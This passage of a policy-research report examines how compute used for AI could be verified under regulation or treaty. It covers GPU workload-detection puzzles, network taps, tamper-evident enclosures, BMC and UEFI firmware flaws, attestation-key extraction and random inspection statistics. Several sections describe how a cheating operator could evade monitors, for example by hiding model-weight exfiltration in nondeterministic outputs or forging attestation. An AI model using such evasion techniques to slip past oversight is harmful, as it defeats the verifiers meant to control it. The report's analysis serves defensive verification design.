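| Trusted | Untrusted | Rough readings from tests that the host runs itself |

The BMC doesn't appear in any of the four. The tests target the first row and come in four kinds:

- **Hash puzzles:** the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. This takes many parallel attempts and a lot of memory.
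- **Matrix puzzles:** these use matrix multiplication, which occupies the parts of the GPU that do most AI work.
- **Delay puzzles:** the GPU squares a large number over and over. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help.
- **Memory tests:** the verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, then at unpredictable times asks for a hash that depends on it.

The puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. Running a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the test pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, and the resulting delay made the model detectable.

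The puzzles ran continuously, used noticeable amounts of power and slowed legitimate work. The memory test hardly affected speed, but it took up 60 gigabytes on a card that usually has 80. The test would suit a GPU that is supposed to be idle or limited to small models much better than one in full use.

Monfared and colleagues didn't set formal thresholds or measure error rates, so nobody yet knows how often the tests would accuse an honest operator. They acknowledge that a prover could forward a challenge to another GPU of the same model, a gap that would matter in a treaty. Cankaya includes memory tests as an option and notes that nobody has yet shown that timing answers over a network can reveal which of two neighbouring servers holds a piece of data.

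### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a set of proposals for putting a second processor next to the AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that resists tampering or reveals it. The added processor would monitor the chip's work, check it against agreed rules and sign the result. Its design would be open to inspection. Aarne, who also argues for extending attestation, helped develop the proposals.

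FlexHEG is closer to on-chip evidence than a tap is, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* classifies tamper-proof enclosures as an on-chip mechanism. A processor beside the GPU could observe training directly, while a tap at the edge of a cluster captures only what enters and leaves. The host and BMC could stay outside the sealed enclosure and remain untrusted. If the whole server were sealed, every routine repair would require breaking the seal.

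Both sides would have to trust the added processor and the seal. Cankaya recommends giving much less priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust, and expects no seal to fully withstand a highly capable adversary in the near future. Cankaya therefore uses seals only as an extra layer and relies on guards, cameras and random inspections.

### What it would cost, and the objections

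In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the initial cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world at under 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the much faster links between GPUs are harder to build and would probably have to sample the traffic at random. A large training run spans many pods, so either the perimeter would have to enclose the whole training cluster or the fast links would need taps.

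Traffic that nobody can reproduce exactly is a bigger problem. A language model's output can vary slightly between runs because computers round numbers, and if the verifier tolerates this variation, the prover can hide messages in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the prover controls every output.

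Other hidden channels are much smaller. A "warden" in the design overwrites the spare fields in each packet with random values, which the two sides generate together, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. A prover could still signal by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day.

Exact repetition would close the largest gap, and it was the main point of dispute in the LessWrong forum discussion under Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*. One commenter objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent exact repetition, and that any update could do the same without warning. The commenter expected companies to move serious work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek's V4 model does so even when the batch size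 changes.

The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on everything before it, so checking one step alone would take a verifier a lot of compute. Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem, and suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models in the meantime. That seems sensible, but the design doesn't yet cover training, which is the main subject of many proposed rules.

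Several commenters worried about false alarms. Cankaya wants AI agents to judge whether an answer served a forbidden purpose, and they will sometimes be wrong. A state could cheat undetected if the verifier got used to dismissing alarms as mistakes. Cankaya acknowledges this and says the two sides need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, but doesn't propose one. The objection weakens Cankaya's argument that a state which wants to stay undetected has to succeed every time.

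Another reader asked whether the system would rule out training across several data centres. Cankaya answered that each site could be its own perimeter, with random sampling of the fibres between them, and that very large clusters will probably make such training unnecessary. Another pointed out that the system doesn't help if a government can build a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called this a very important problem, with a solution that is more political than technical.

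Guarding the monitored sites would probably be the largest continuing expense. Cankaya's list of what to guard includes the outer perimeter, everyone who enters, the devices they handle, the cables to the taps, and any radio or sound signals from the servers. Keeping leaks below a kilobit per second is more realistic than stopping them completely, and at that rate leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The prover needs much stricter protection from the verifier's machines in the auditing environment, because even a few bits about its secrets could be valuable.

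Nobody has tested the whole system. The simulated warden in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have run a warden at that speed on a programmable network switch, but Cankaya says that nobody has built one directly into simple hardware, which a treaty would probably need. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verification for data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Like the system described here, it would rely on narrow-purpose devices in data centres and a separate facility that both sides have verified.

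## Does a flaw in the BMC or host firmware spoil the evidence?

Different parts of a server produce different kinds of evidence, and a flaw in one part weakens some kinds far more than others. People want to collect evidence outside the server because they don't trust what runs inside it. They have some reason for this, since researchers keep finding serious flaws in BMCs and host firmware, and attackers have used several.

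### A BMC flaw that attackers have used

AMI makes MegaRAC, a BMC firmware that many server makers adapt for their own machines. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*, AMI's BMCs are in millions of devices, including some from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, catalogued as CVE-2024-54085, with the maximum severity score of 10.

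An attacker only needed to reach the BMC's Redfish interface to bypass the login and take control of the server. They could then install malware, alter firmware and damage parts by changing their voltage. Eclypsium warned that an attacker might also send commands to every other BMC on the same management network segment and keep all the machines restarting.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, but not in NVIDIA's. A search of the internet found more than 1,000 MegaRAC controllers that might be open to attack. Many more would be open to attack by someone already inside a company's network.

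AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5 of the firmware, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Each server maker then had to build the fix into its own firmware and send it to customers. On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used and set a deadline of 16 July for acting on it.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* lists two earlier sets of MegaRAC flaws, from December 2022 and July 2023. One of the 2023 flaws, like the 2025 flaw, let attackers bypass the login, and when the 2025 flaw was disclosed, nobody knew whether it came from an incomplete patch. Eclypsium's *BMC&C Lights Out Forever* (2023) explains that an attacker could use the 2023 flaws over the network or from a compromised host operating system. A separate management network would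 block only attacks over the network.

### Flaws across many vendors

In August 2026 Moore, who founded the security company runZero, presented flaws in BMCs from most of the big server makers. runZero (2026) lists eight affected families: OpenBMC, which is open-source firmware, and products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu. TechSpot adds Huawei, Lenovo and systems that H3C and NVIDIA derived from OpenBMC. Many of the flaws are in how these products handle IPMI, the older management interface. Some let an attacker skip login checks and gain limited access, which other flaws then extend to full control.

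Over about a month, Moore used AI models to take apart 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. This produced 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. runZero held back the technical details until vendors had time to respond. In the meantime, it advised owners to follow vendors' advisories and keep BMCs off the public internet.

Moore also scanned the internet to see how many BMCs outsiders could reach:

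| What the scan found | Number |
|---|---|
| Devices that answered | 126,151 |
| BMCs | 83,659 |
| Decoys that somebody had set up to attract attackers | 27,796 |
| Devices that answered IPMI requests | 40,634 |
| Devices that gave a password hash to anyone who asked | 24,129 |
| Devices that accepted a login with no username | 7,614 |
| Devices that accepted a login with no password | 697 |

TechSpot reports higher figures, with more than 86,000 exposed BMCs, 54% of which had at least one critical flaw. It puts the number with the password-hash flaw, which became public in 2013, at up to 75,000. Only 40,634 devices answered IPMI requests in this scan, so 75,000 can't be the number that returned a hash, and 24,129 is the safer figure. The IPMI standard requires the behaviour behind this flaw, so a vendor can't patch it out without breaking the standard.

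None of these counts separates AI servers from other servers. A well-run AI cluster keeps its BMCs on a private network, so an internet scan would not find them. TechSpot's other figure is more relevant to such a cluster. Of 126,761 BMCs inside company networks, nearly 29%, or about 37,000, had a critical flaw. Owners evidently patch BMCs slowly even when they know about them.

On 15 September Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user gain more privileges than the owner granted. These flaws may matter more for AI than the larger August list because, as Eclypsium noted in 2023, operators of very large data centres often use OpenBMC.

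### Firmware updates that should have failed

Most BMC flaws let an intruder misuse genuine firmware, but a few let the intruder replace it, which is worse for a verifier who relies on signatures.

Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, checks a signature before its BMCs install new firmware. A flaw made public in January 2025 let someone with administrator access to the BMC install altered firmware anyway. Researchers at the security company Binarly bypassed Supermicro's fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, both made public in September 2025. They then bypassed the second round of fixes. Supermicro released a third round in January 2026, and Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded in *Have you patched?* (2026) that the problem was solved.

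On one of the two models that Binarly studied, altered code ran even with the BMC's root-of-trust feature turned on. Ivanov also points out that Supermicro still uses the same signing key, and that on this model the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder who already controls the BMC might disable it. Ivanov gives no count of vulnerable machines but says a wide range of Supermicro products use one of the two flawed checks. The official record for one of the September flaws, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), includes a US government assessment that lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as total.

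The Supermicro flaws are the most troubling of the BMC cases for verification, because they let someone with the password run BMC firmware that Supermicro had never approved. A server's owner has the password, and so gains little from a flaw that bypasses the login.

In December 2021, the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported finding malware, which it called iLOBleed, in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 BMC. Hulshof (2021), in *DIVD-2021-00039*, describes it as the first known iLO rootkit, meaning malware that hides itself deep in a system. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which the attacker used the BMC to remain on a server after its operating system was reinstalled.

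When an administrator tried to replace the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update and displayed a false success message. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, Amnpardaz noticed because the infected BMC displayed the new version number on a login page with the old design. The attacker had not copied HPE's new design, a mistake that a more careful attacker would have avoided.

HPE (2022) says that it fixed the underlying flaw in 2017, three years before the first incidents that Amnpardaz investigated, and that the newer iLO 5 was not vulnerable. Nobody has published a count of infected servers. The case is still the best available evidence that a compromised BMC can misreport its own firmware version to its owner, because one has done so in practice. A verifier should therefore ignore any firmware version a BMC reports for itself unless a separate chip has signed the measurement.

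### Flaws in host firmware

In October 2026 TianoCore, the open-source project that maintains the EDK II code, disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2026-97631, which it rated 9.5 out of 10. Most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware from EDK II. In December, reports described an "18-year-old" EDK II flaw that AI models had found. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) confirms that this is the same flaw. The October coverage dated the flaw to code from November 2010 and so called it 16 years old, but Google and Anthropic traced the original mistake to April 2008.

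The flaw is in the driver that lets a server load its operating system over the network, which companies often do to set up servers in bulk. An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine during the short time it is starting this way, and can then reliably crash the start-up. Running code before the operating system loads is harder because the attacker must know the exact firmware build. Google's engineers did this in the laboratory and started an unsigned operating system with secure boot still enabled.

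Nobody has counted the exposed machines. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, notes that virtually all major server makers use EDK II, but that the flaw matters only where machines start over the network. Harper also describes an exploit "in circulation". ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) says attack code was public but found no reports of actual attacks by 2 December. TianoCore has fixed the code, and server makers are releasing new firmware model by model, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

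Two other findings from 2026 also concern secure boot:

- **A diagnostic tool left in the firmware.** CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) describes how someone with enough privileges to change a server's list of boot options could start the tool and get past secure boot. AMI, Cisco, Gigabyte and the firmware company Insyde said that they were affected, and firmware updates fix the problem. In September the status of Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro was still unknown.
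- **Old programs with valid signatures.** According to Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026), the security firm ESET found 11 defective start-up programs that still had Microsoft's signature, at least one of them from 2013. Even a novice could have used them to get round secure boot.

These flaws matter little to a verifier who suspects the owner, because the owner could already approve its own software under secure boot. They do more harm to measured boot. If an attacker takes over genuine firmware while it runs, the firmware's own measurement is still correct, but the attacker controls the code that measures the bootloader. Google demonstrated its attack against secure boot, so the effect on measured boot is an inference from the design, not a test result.

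### Which evidence a compromised BMC can falsify

The next table shows the likely effect on five kinds of evidence if an attacker has complete control of a BMC, including its firmware, but has not extracted any key from the processor, the GPUs or the security chips. For comparison, it also shows the effect of a host firmware takeover.

| Evidence | Who signs it | Attacker controls the BMC | Attacker controls the host firmware |
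|---|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature and fan readings from the BMC | Nobody | Can falsify or withhold | Can falsify only by also getting into the BMC |
| BMC event logs and parts inventory | Nobody | Can falsify, erase or withhold | Can falsify if the host has administrator rights over the BMC |
| Measured-boot record | TPM | Can withhold but not forge; changes after start-up don't show | Can falsify the later measurements |
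| Confidential virtual machine report | Processor | Can withhold but, by design, not forge | Can withhold but, by design, not forge |
| GPU report | GPU | Can withhold but, by design, not forge | Can withhold but, by design, not forge |

The BMC can disrupt the collection of any evidence by switching off the server, but it cannot alter the signed content of a report.

**Sensor readings and logs.** A flaw in the BMC can spoil the evidence in the first two rows. The readings are plain text, and iLOBleed has shown that a BMC can give false information. Someone can also alter the logs without compromising the BMC. In the firmware that Moore examined, an ordinary operator account, one level below administrator, can clear the event log. Even an uncompromised BMC can hold a false inventory. Network cards, power supplies and other parts report their own identities to it, and Moore found that nothing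 on that internal connection authenticates these reports. A counterfeit part could therefore identify itself as something else.

A verifier can still use BMC readings if it has an independent source to compare them with. If eight servers in a rack each report 3 kilowatts through their BMCs, but a meter on the rack's supply shows 90 kilowatts, at least one of the sources is wrong.

The BMC can't forge the measured boot record because it doesn't hold the TPM's signing key. A compromised BMC could make the host start from a different disk image, but the record would contain a different hash, provided that the host firmware measured the boot correctly.

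Changes after start-up are a bigger problem. Moore's history of BMC research describes work from 2019 showing that the BMC in HPE and Dell servers could read the host's memory directly. On the HPE servers, the BMC could also write to that memory, and the host's operating system could not detect this. A TPM records what the server loaded, so its signed report would still look correct after the BMC had changed the software in memory.

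*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about its own design, which lets a tenant attest a rented server before using it. The design protects against altered firmware that the main processor runs, but not against altered firmware in a BMC, a network card or a GPU. The paper suggests using hardware to restrict which parts of memory each device can reach.

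**Confidential virtual machines.** A BMC that read the encrypted memory would get scrambled data. But the fourth row of the table describes only how the protection is designed to work, and the results of the closest published test are discouraging.

*PMFault* (2023) attacked SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. In experiments on Supermicro X11 boards, an attacker with administrator rights on the host used the server's management interface to cause errors in the protected program's calculations, and recovered secrets from it. According to the paper, a dishonest hosting company could do the same. SGX's attestation did not reveal the attack, because it does not cover the BMC or its firmware.

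In an attack like this, the processor would still sign an accurate report of the program it had started, but the protection that the report attests to would fail afterwards. *PMFault* covers one older technology on one generation of boards, so it doesn't show that Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP or NVIDIA's GPUs have the same weakness. But it does show that a BMC can do harm even when the design leaves it out of the trusted computing base.

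**GPU reports.** NVIDIA designed the GPU's confidential mode to withstand a hostile BMC, and a minimum-version rule like Alder's would detect older GPU firmware installed by the BMC.

### What withholding achieves

An attacker who can only withhold reports may still cause trouble, because a missing report looks the same whether the cause is a fault, sabotage or cheating. If a cluster has 25,000 servers and one in 200 fails to report on an ordinary day, the verifier has 125 missing reports a day, and a handful of deliberate ones would be hard to pick out. Google solves this within its own company by giving no work to a machine that fails attestation. A regulator or treaty partner would need an equivalent rule, such as a fixed time for repair and an inspection if the same servers keep failing.

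Flaws in BMCs also make it harder to tell who is responsible for false evidence. If an outsider could have broken into a BMC, an operator caught with false readings can blame an intruder, and an intruder could sabotage an honest operator's evidence. Both problems are smaller when the evidence is signed with keys that the BMC doesn't hold.

A flaw in the BMC or host firmware therefore weakens some of the three views more than others. It does little to the case for off-chip evidence, which already assumes that this firmware may be compromised. It weakens the case for attestation mainly if the protection around the signing hardware fails. It weakens the case for telemetry from trusted operators more than supporters might expect, because a tenant who breaks into the BMC can tamper with the only source of readings that the provider still controls when the tenant runs the GPU driver.

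### The defenders' reply

Security engineers have remedies for most of these problems. The usual ones include a root of trust outside the BMC, signed updates, an isolated management network and open firmware.

A separate root-of-trust chip checks or measures the BMC's firmware from outside the BMC, so malware like iLOBleed could not hide behind a false version number. In the Supermicro case, altered code ran with the root-of-trust feature on, but Ivanov's example of hardware that supports the feature is a BMC chip, the Aspeed AST2600. The case is therefore stronger evidence against checks inside the BMC than against a separate chip. A separate chip still can't tell whether approved firmware is flawed. The MegaRAC flaw was in AMI's own code, and a measurement of that code would have matched the reference value until somebody withdrew the value.

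Supermicro's first two fixes show how easily a company can get signed updates wrong. Ivanov recommends changing the signing key after such a failure, so that old firmware no longer passes the signature check. The third round of fixes also blocks older versions by other means.

runZero and the US agencies recommend an isolated management network, which would protect the 83,659 BMCs in Moore's scan from strangers but not from an attacker on the host. Moore found that OpenBMC treats commands that a host administrator sends over the internal link as if they came from a BMC administrator, and the filter that would restrict them is optional. So a tenant who rents a whole physical server could have full rights over its BMC.

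Cloud software can open a similar route. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that cloud companies use to manage physical servers. Until a fix in July, a user with permission to set up a server through Ironic could send commands to that server's BMC. This would have been a serious problem for a provider that relied on BMC readings to check its tenants.

*Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020), a paper on supercomputers, proposes that only the BMC should be able to change the BIOS and BMC firmware and their settings, over its own network. Users of the host would get read-only access or none. This would stop tenants from changing the firmware or its settings, and it would make the BMC more powerful, which helps a verifier who trusts only the operator.

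Anyone can inspect open firmware, and a verifier can build it and calculate the reference value independently. Yet EDK II is open, and its network-boot flaw lasted 18 years. The Hacker News reports that the package containing the flaw has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and that TianoCore ranked it in February as its highest-priority unmaintained package. Openness did eventually help, because Anthropic's model found the flaw from the code alone. Closed firmware is not much of a barrier to attackers, since Moore could use standard tools to extract a full file system from at least some firmware of 33 of the 40 vendors.

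I think the separate root of trust is the most useful of the four for verification because it is the only one that produces signed evidence about the BMC.

### Do AI clusters have these defences?

The best evidence is Google's account of attesting its own data centres. NVIDIA puts separate root-of-trust chips in the DGX B300 and also supplies a cluster design with an isolated management network. A remark by Eclypsium suggests that open BMC firmware is common in very large data centres, and TechSpot mentions NVIDIA systems derived from it.

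Most of this is evidence about products and recommendations. A manual shows that a chip is present, but an outsider also needs to know whether the operator keeps the firmware up to date, has limited what the host can do to the BMC, and checks the root of trust's measurements against anything. NVIDIA's key-release checks for confidential containers don't cover the BMC's firmware. An AI company may well secure its machines much better than the owners of the 37,000 vulnerable machines in the corporate scan, but a verifier shouldn't have to assume that it does.

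### Tests that would settle the point

The most useful experiment would give a test team full control of the BMC in a current AI server, with TDX or SEV-SNP on the host and Blackwell or Rubin GPUs in confidential mode. An outside verifier would then attest the server as usual while the team tried to do three things:

1. Make the verifier accept a report about software or firmware that the server was not running.
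2. Read or change data in the confidential virtual machine or on the GPUs after a successful attestation.
3. Make reports fail in a way that looked like an ordinary fault.

The team should repeat the test with host firmware it controls, and on servers from several makers, since the Supermicro and HPE cases differed so much. *PMFault* is a model for testing across makers. Like runZero and Google, the team could give the details to the vendors first and publish once fixes are available, with results for each kind of evidence.

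If the team succeeded at either of the first two tasks, the BMC would belong in the trusted computing base, and key-release policies would have to check its firmware as they now check the GPU's. If several independent teams failed at both, a verifier could treat BMC flaws as a threat to sensor readings, logs and the steady delivery of reports, but still rely on the signed reports.

A survey of working AI clusters would answer the remaining question. It should collect signed measurements of BMC firmware, because a questionnaire would only record what operators believe about their machines. For example, iLOBleed's victims wrongly believed they had updated their BMC firmware.

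## Does attestation hold when the server's owner is the suspect?

An intruder who takes over a BMC usually works through a network and tries to avoid detection, while the server's owner can open the case and take as long as needed.

Chip makers built confidential computing for a different situation, in which a customer rents a machine and doesn't want the cloud company to see its data. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the cloud company runs the chip, the processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data. Of the three, only the cloud company might want to break the protection, and it would lose customers if they found out.

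When a regulator checks an AI company that owns its data centre, the company runs the chips and controls the data, so it has no need to break the encryption. It would want to forge a report, which requires a key that can sign reports. A state-backed company may also have access to chip laboratories, and its staff may be under orders to keep quiet.

### Keys taken from current servers

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed that they had recovered attestation keys from current Intel and AMD servers, using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that passes a verifier's checks. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the processor's protection.

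Intel's notice about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6, and maintains the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD (2025) also said that they fall outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand, and that it planned no mitigations. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what these protections are supposed to withstand.

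For cloud customers, the vendors' position is easier to defend. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area that confidential computing creates.) The review also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google, as saying that it is meant to make forced disclosure of customers' data "technically too expensive". A cloud company has good reason to keep its guards honest, but guards offer no such protection when the server's owner is the suspect, because they work for the owner.

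No firmware update can remove the weakness, according to the same review, so it will last as long as the hardware does. The industry has responded in other ways:

- In August 2026 AMD disclosed a different flaw that also requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware fixes for it, which the company issued as an extra layer of defence even though the flaw is outside its threat model.
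- In May 2026 the Trusted Computing Group drafted guidance for data centres on protecting the connection between a TPM and the rest of the server from physical attack.
- Intel proposed a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner, so that a customer can tell a cloud company's server from one in a stranger's garage. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out its format.

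Intel's statement helps a tenant much more than it helps a regulator. Bronk and colleagues note that the statement is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it, and the usual signer would be the owner or its cloud company. The format has no way to cancel a single statement, and Intel's tool makes each one last five years unless the signer chooses otherwise. But someone other than the owner may sign, so a team of inspectors could in principle use the format to build a trusted list of who owns which processors, which an outside verifier otherwise lacks. When the Ritual engineer wrote, Intel had not yet released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

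Some blockchain networks have already faced a version of the regulator's problem. They let strangers join with their own servers if the servers passed attestation, so the owner of each machine was also the person most likely to cheat. After the 2025 attacks, every network that published a response either already had a control beyond attestation over who could join or added one.

### The chip maker as signing authority

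Even if the servers were perfectly guarded, the verifier would still depend on the chipmakers. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD certify the keys in their own chips, and NVIDIA also runs the services that verifiers use to check its GPUs.

Baker and colleagues consider what a verifier would have to do if it trusted none of these companies. Security researchers often assume that a factory may have tampered with a chip but that the designer is honest. A verifier that also suspects the designer must check that the chip matches its published design and that the design has no back door. The designer might also understate the chip's speed, which would distort any estimate of how much computing a cluster had done.

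Reference values are a problem too, because a vendor could approve firmware that contains a back door. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier jointly calculate their own values by simulating an approved start-up in a protected environment that keeps each side's secrets from the other. But the researchers acknowledge that this environment is secure only if the verifier has some other reason to trust the hardware it runs on.

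A vendor normally decides what firmware its chips accept by signing updates. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's key and giving the verifier the authority to sign instead. Revoking keys is routine in cryptography, but this would let a rival decide what the prover's chips can run. The prover might agree only if both sides had to approve each update.

When Intel learns of a flaw in its protected environments, it follows a process that its *Platform Security Guidance* calls "Trusted Computing Base Recovery". Intel releases newly signed components, operators install them, and attestation then shows which machines are up to date. This works well for flaws that Intel acknowledges and can patch, but it would not help a verifier that suspected Intel of hiding a flaw.

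Governments can also pressure vendors. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, which the US government uses to demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer argues that similar legal powers might force a chip maker to hand over the keys of individual processors, but calls this speculative because it assumes that Intel and AMD keep the necessary secrets after manufacture.

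### Reasons for doubt and a four-part remedy

Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025, before the key-recovery attacks, that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. In several other cases, individual researchers with small budgets had defeated leading companies' security features.

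Outside testing was also rare. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies seldom ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, and NVIDIA had no programme to pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies that do pay rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw, and a state intelligence service could easily outbid them.

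The count of 55 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of known flaws depends partly on how closely a technology has been examined. The count also comes from Intel, which has a commercial interest in the comparison. In a later edition of the report, Intel (2026) says AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025.

Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX in 2025 and found vulnerabilities, all of which Intel says it has fixed. GPUs are harder for outsiders to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's proprietary design and a shortage of detailed specifications hinder security researchers.

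Baker and colleagues propose a four-part remedy, which would have to cover everything from the verifier's own software down to the silicon:

1. **Disclosure.** Companies publish their designs or reveal them under protection, or the verifier uses a designer and a factory that it trusts. Baker and colleagues expect resistance, but note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.
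2. **Authentication.** The verifier checks that real chips match the disclosed designs. It takes a random sample, strips the chips layer by layer and scans each layer with an electron microscope. This destroys the chips, which can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories can work faster by scanning a different layer on each of many copies.
3. **Testing.** Experts attack the design, and mathematicians or AI systems try to prove that its most important code is correct. Such proofs are realistic only for small programs. Linux has millions of lines of code, while some hypervisors have only tens of thousands.
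4. **Repair.** Vendors patch software and most firmware. A flaw in the silicon may leave no choice but to revoke the chips' keys, stop using the chips or verify by other means.

Researchers disagree about the second step. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that scanning only the right part of a chip could reveal even very subtle back doors, while Cankaya considers some back doors nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope. The fourth step could be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

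The remedy mainly addresses distrust of the vendor. Thorough testing might have revealed the weakness behind the 2025 attacks before the chips went on sale, but it can't repair chips already in data centres.

### Making cheating detectable

A verifier may not need unbreakable hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts adversaries into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. It argues that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance, which means that equipment may fail under attack but will show that somebody attacked it. The paper compares this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

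Baker and colleagues apply the same standard to secure boot, which they say need only be tamper-evident if inspectors check machines at random. Seals would show whether anybody had opened a server case. Most data centres already have security cameras, and inspectors could use tamper-evident ones, as the IAEA does, and check them on site. The prover's staff would accompany the inspectors everywhere to protect its secrets, a long-standing practice in nuclear arms control.

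Suppose a company owns 25,000 servers and has altered 250 of them, or 1%, so that they can send false reports. Inspectors choose 300 servers at random. Each has a 99% chance of being untouched, so the chance that all 300 are untouched is about 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one altered server by checking 1.2% of the total. The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the cluster, so 300 would work about as well for 250,000 servers with 1% altered.

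This assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered server. If inspectors sometimes miss one, the chance of finding at least one becomes:

1 − (1 − share altered × chance of recognition)^number inspected

| Share of servers altered | Chance of recognising an altered server | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
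| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |

Repeating the inspection every three months would raise the 78% to 99.8% within a year if each miss were due to chance. If inspectors missed an altered server because the alteration was invisible, they would keep missing it. Giving inspectors a mixture of altered and untouched servers and counting their mistakes would measure their skill.

The calculation also assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of servers, and that the company cannot predict which ones they will choose or replace a server before they reach it. If the company could restore an altered server without leaving a trace, inspectors would find nothing wrong with it, so they would need seals and cameras between visits. Finally, the calculation assumes that cheating requires altering many servers. Cheating would be much easier if the verifier accepted the same key from several machines, so it should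 accept each key only from the listed server it belongs to.

Cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the gain. Suppose a secret training run is worth $500 million to a company, which keeps that benefit even if inspectors catch it. A penalty of about $530 million would be enough to deter the company if the chance of detection were 95%, but at 26% the penalty would have to be more than $1.9 billion.

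Baker and colleagues expect a cheating company to choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so more inspections don't always help. If that route were a hidden data centre with a 30% chance of detection, checking the company's declared servers more carefully wouldn't raise that chance. Detection must also come soon enough to matter, since a company could finish a three-month training run between annual inspections.

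Deterrence is harder between states. Baker and colleagues list possible penalties such as sanctions, export controls and the loss of shared AI benefits, but these would also hurt the states that imposed them. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept any of them. Findings can also be ambiguous, since a broken seal may only mean that a technician was careless. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving on, if necessary, to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

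### The three relationships again

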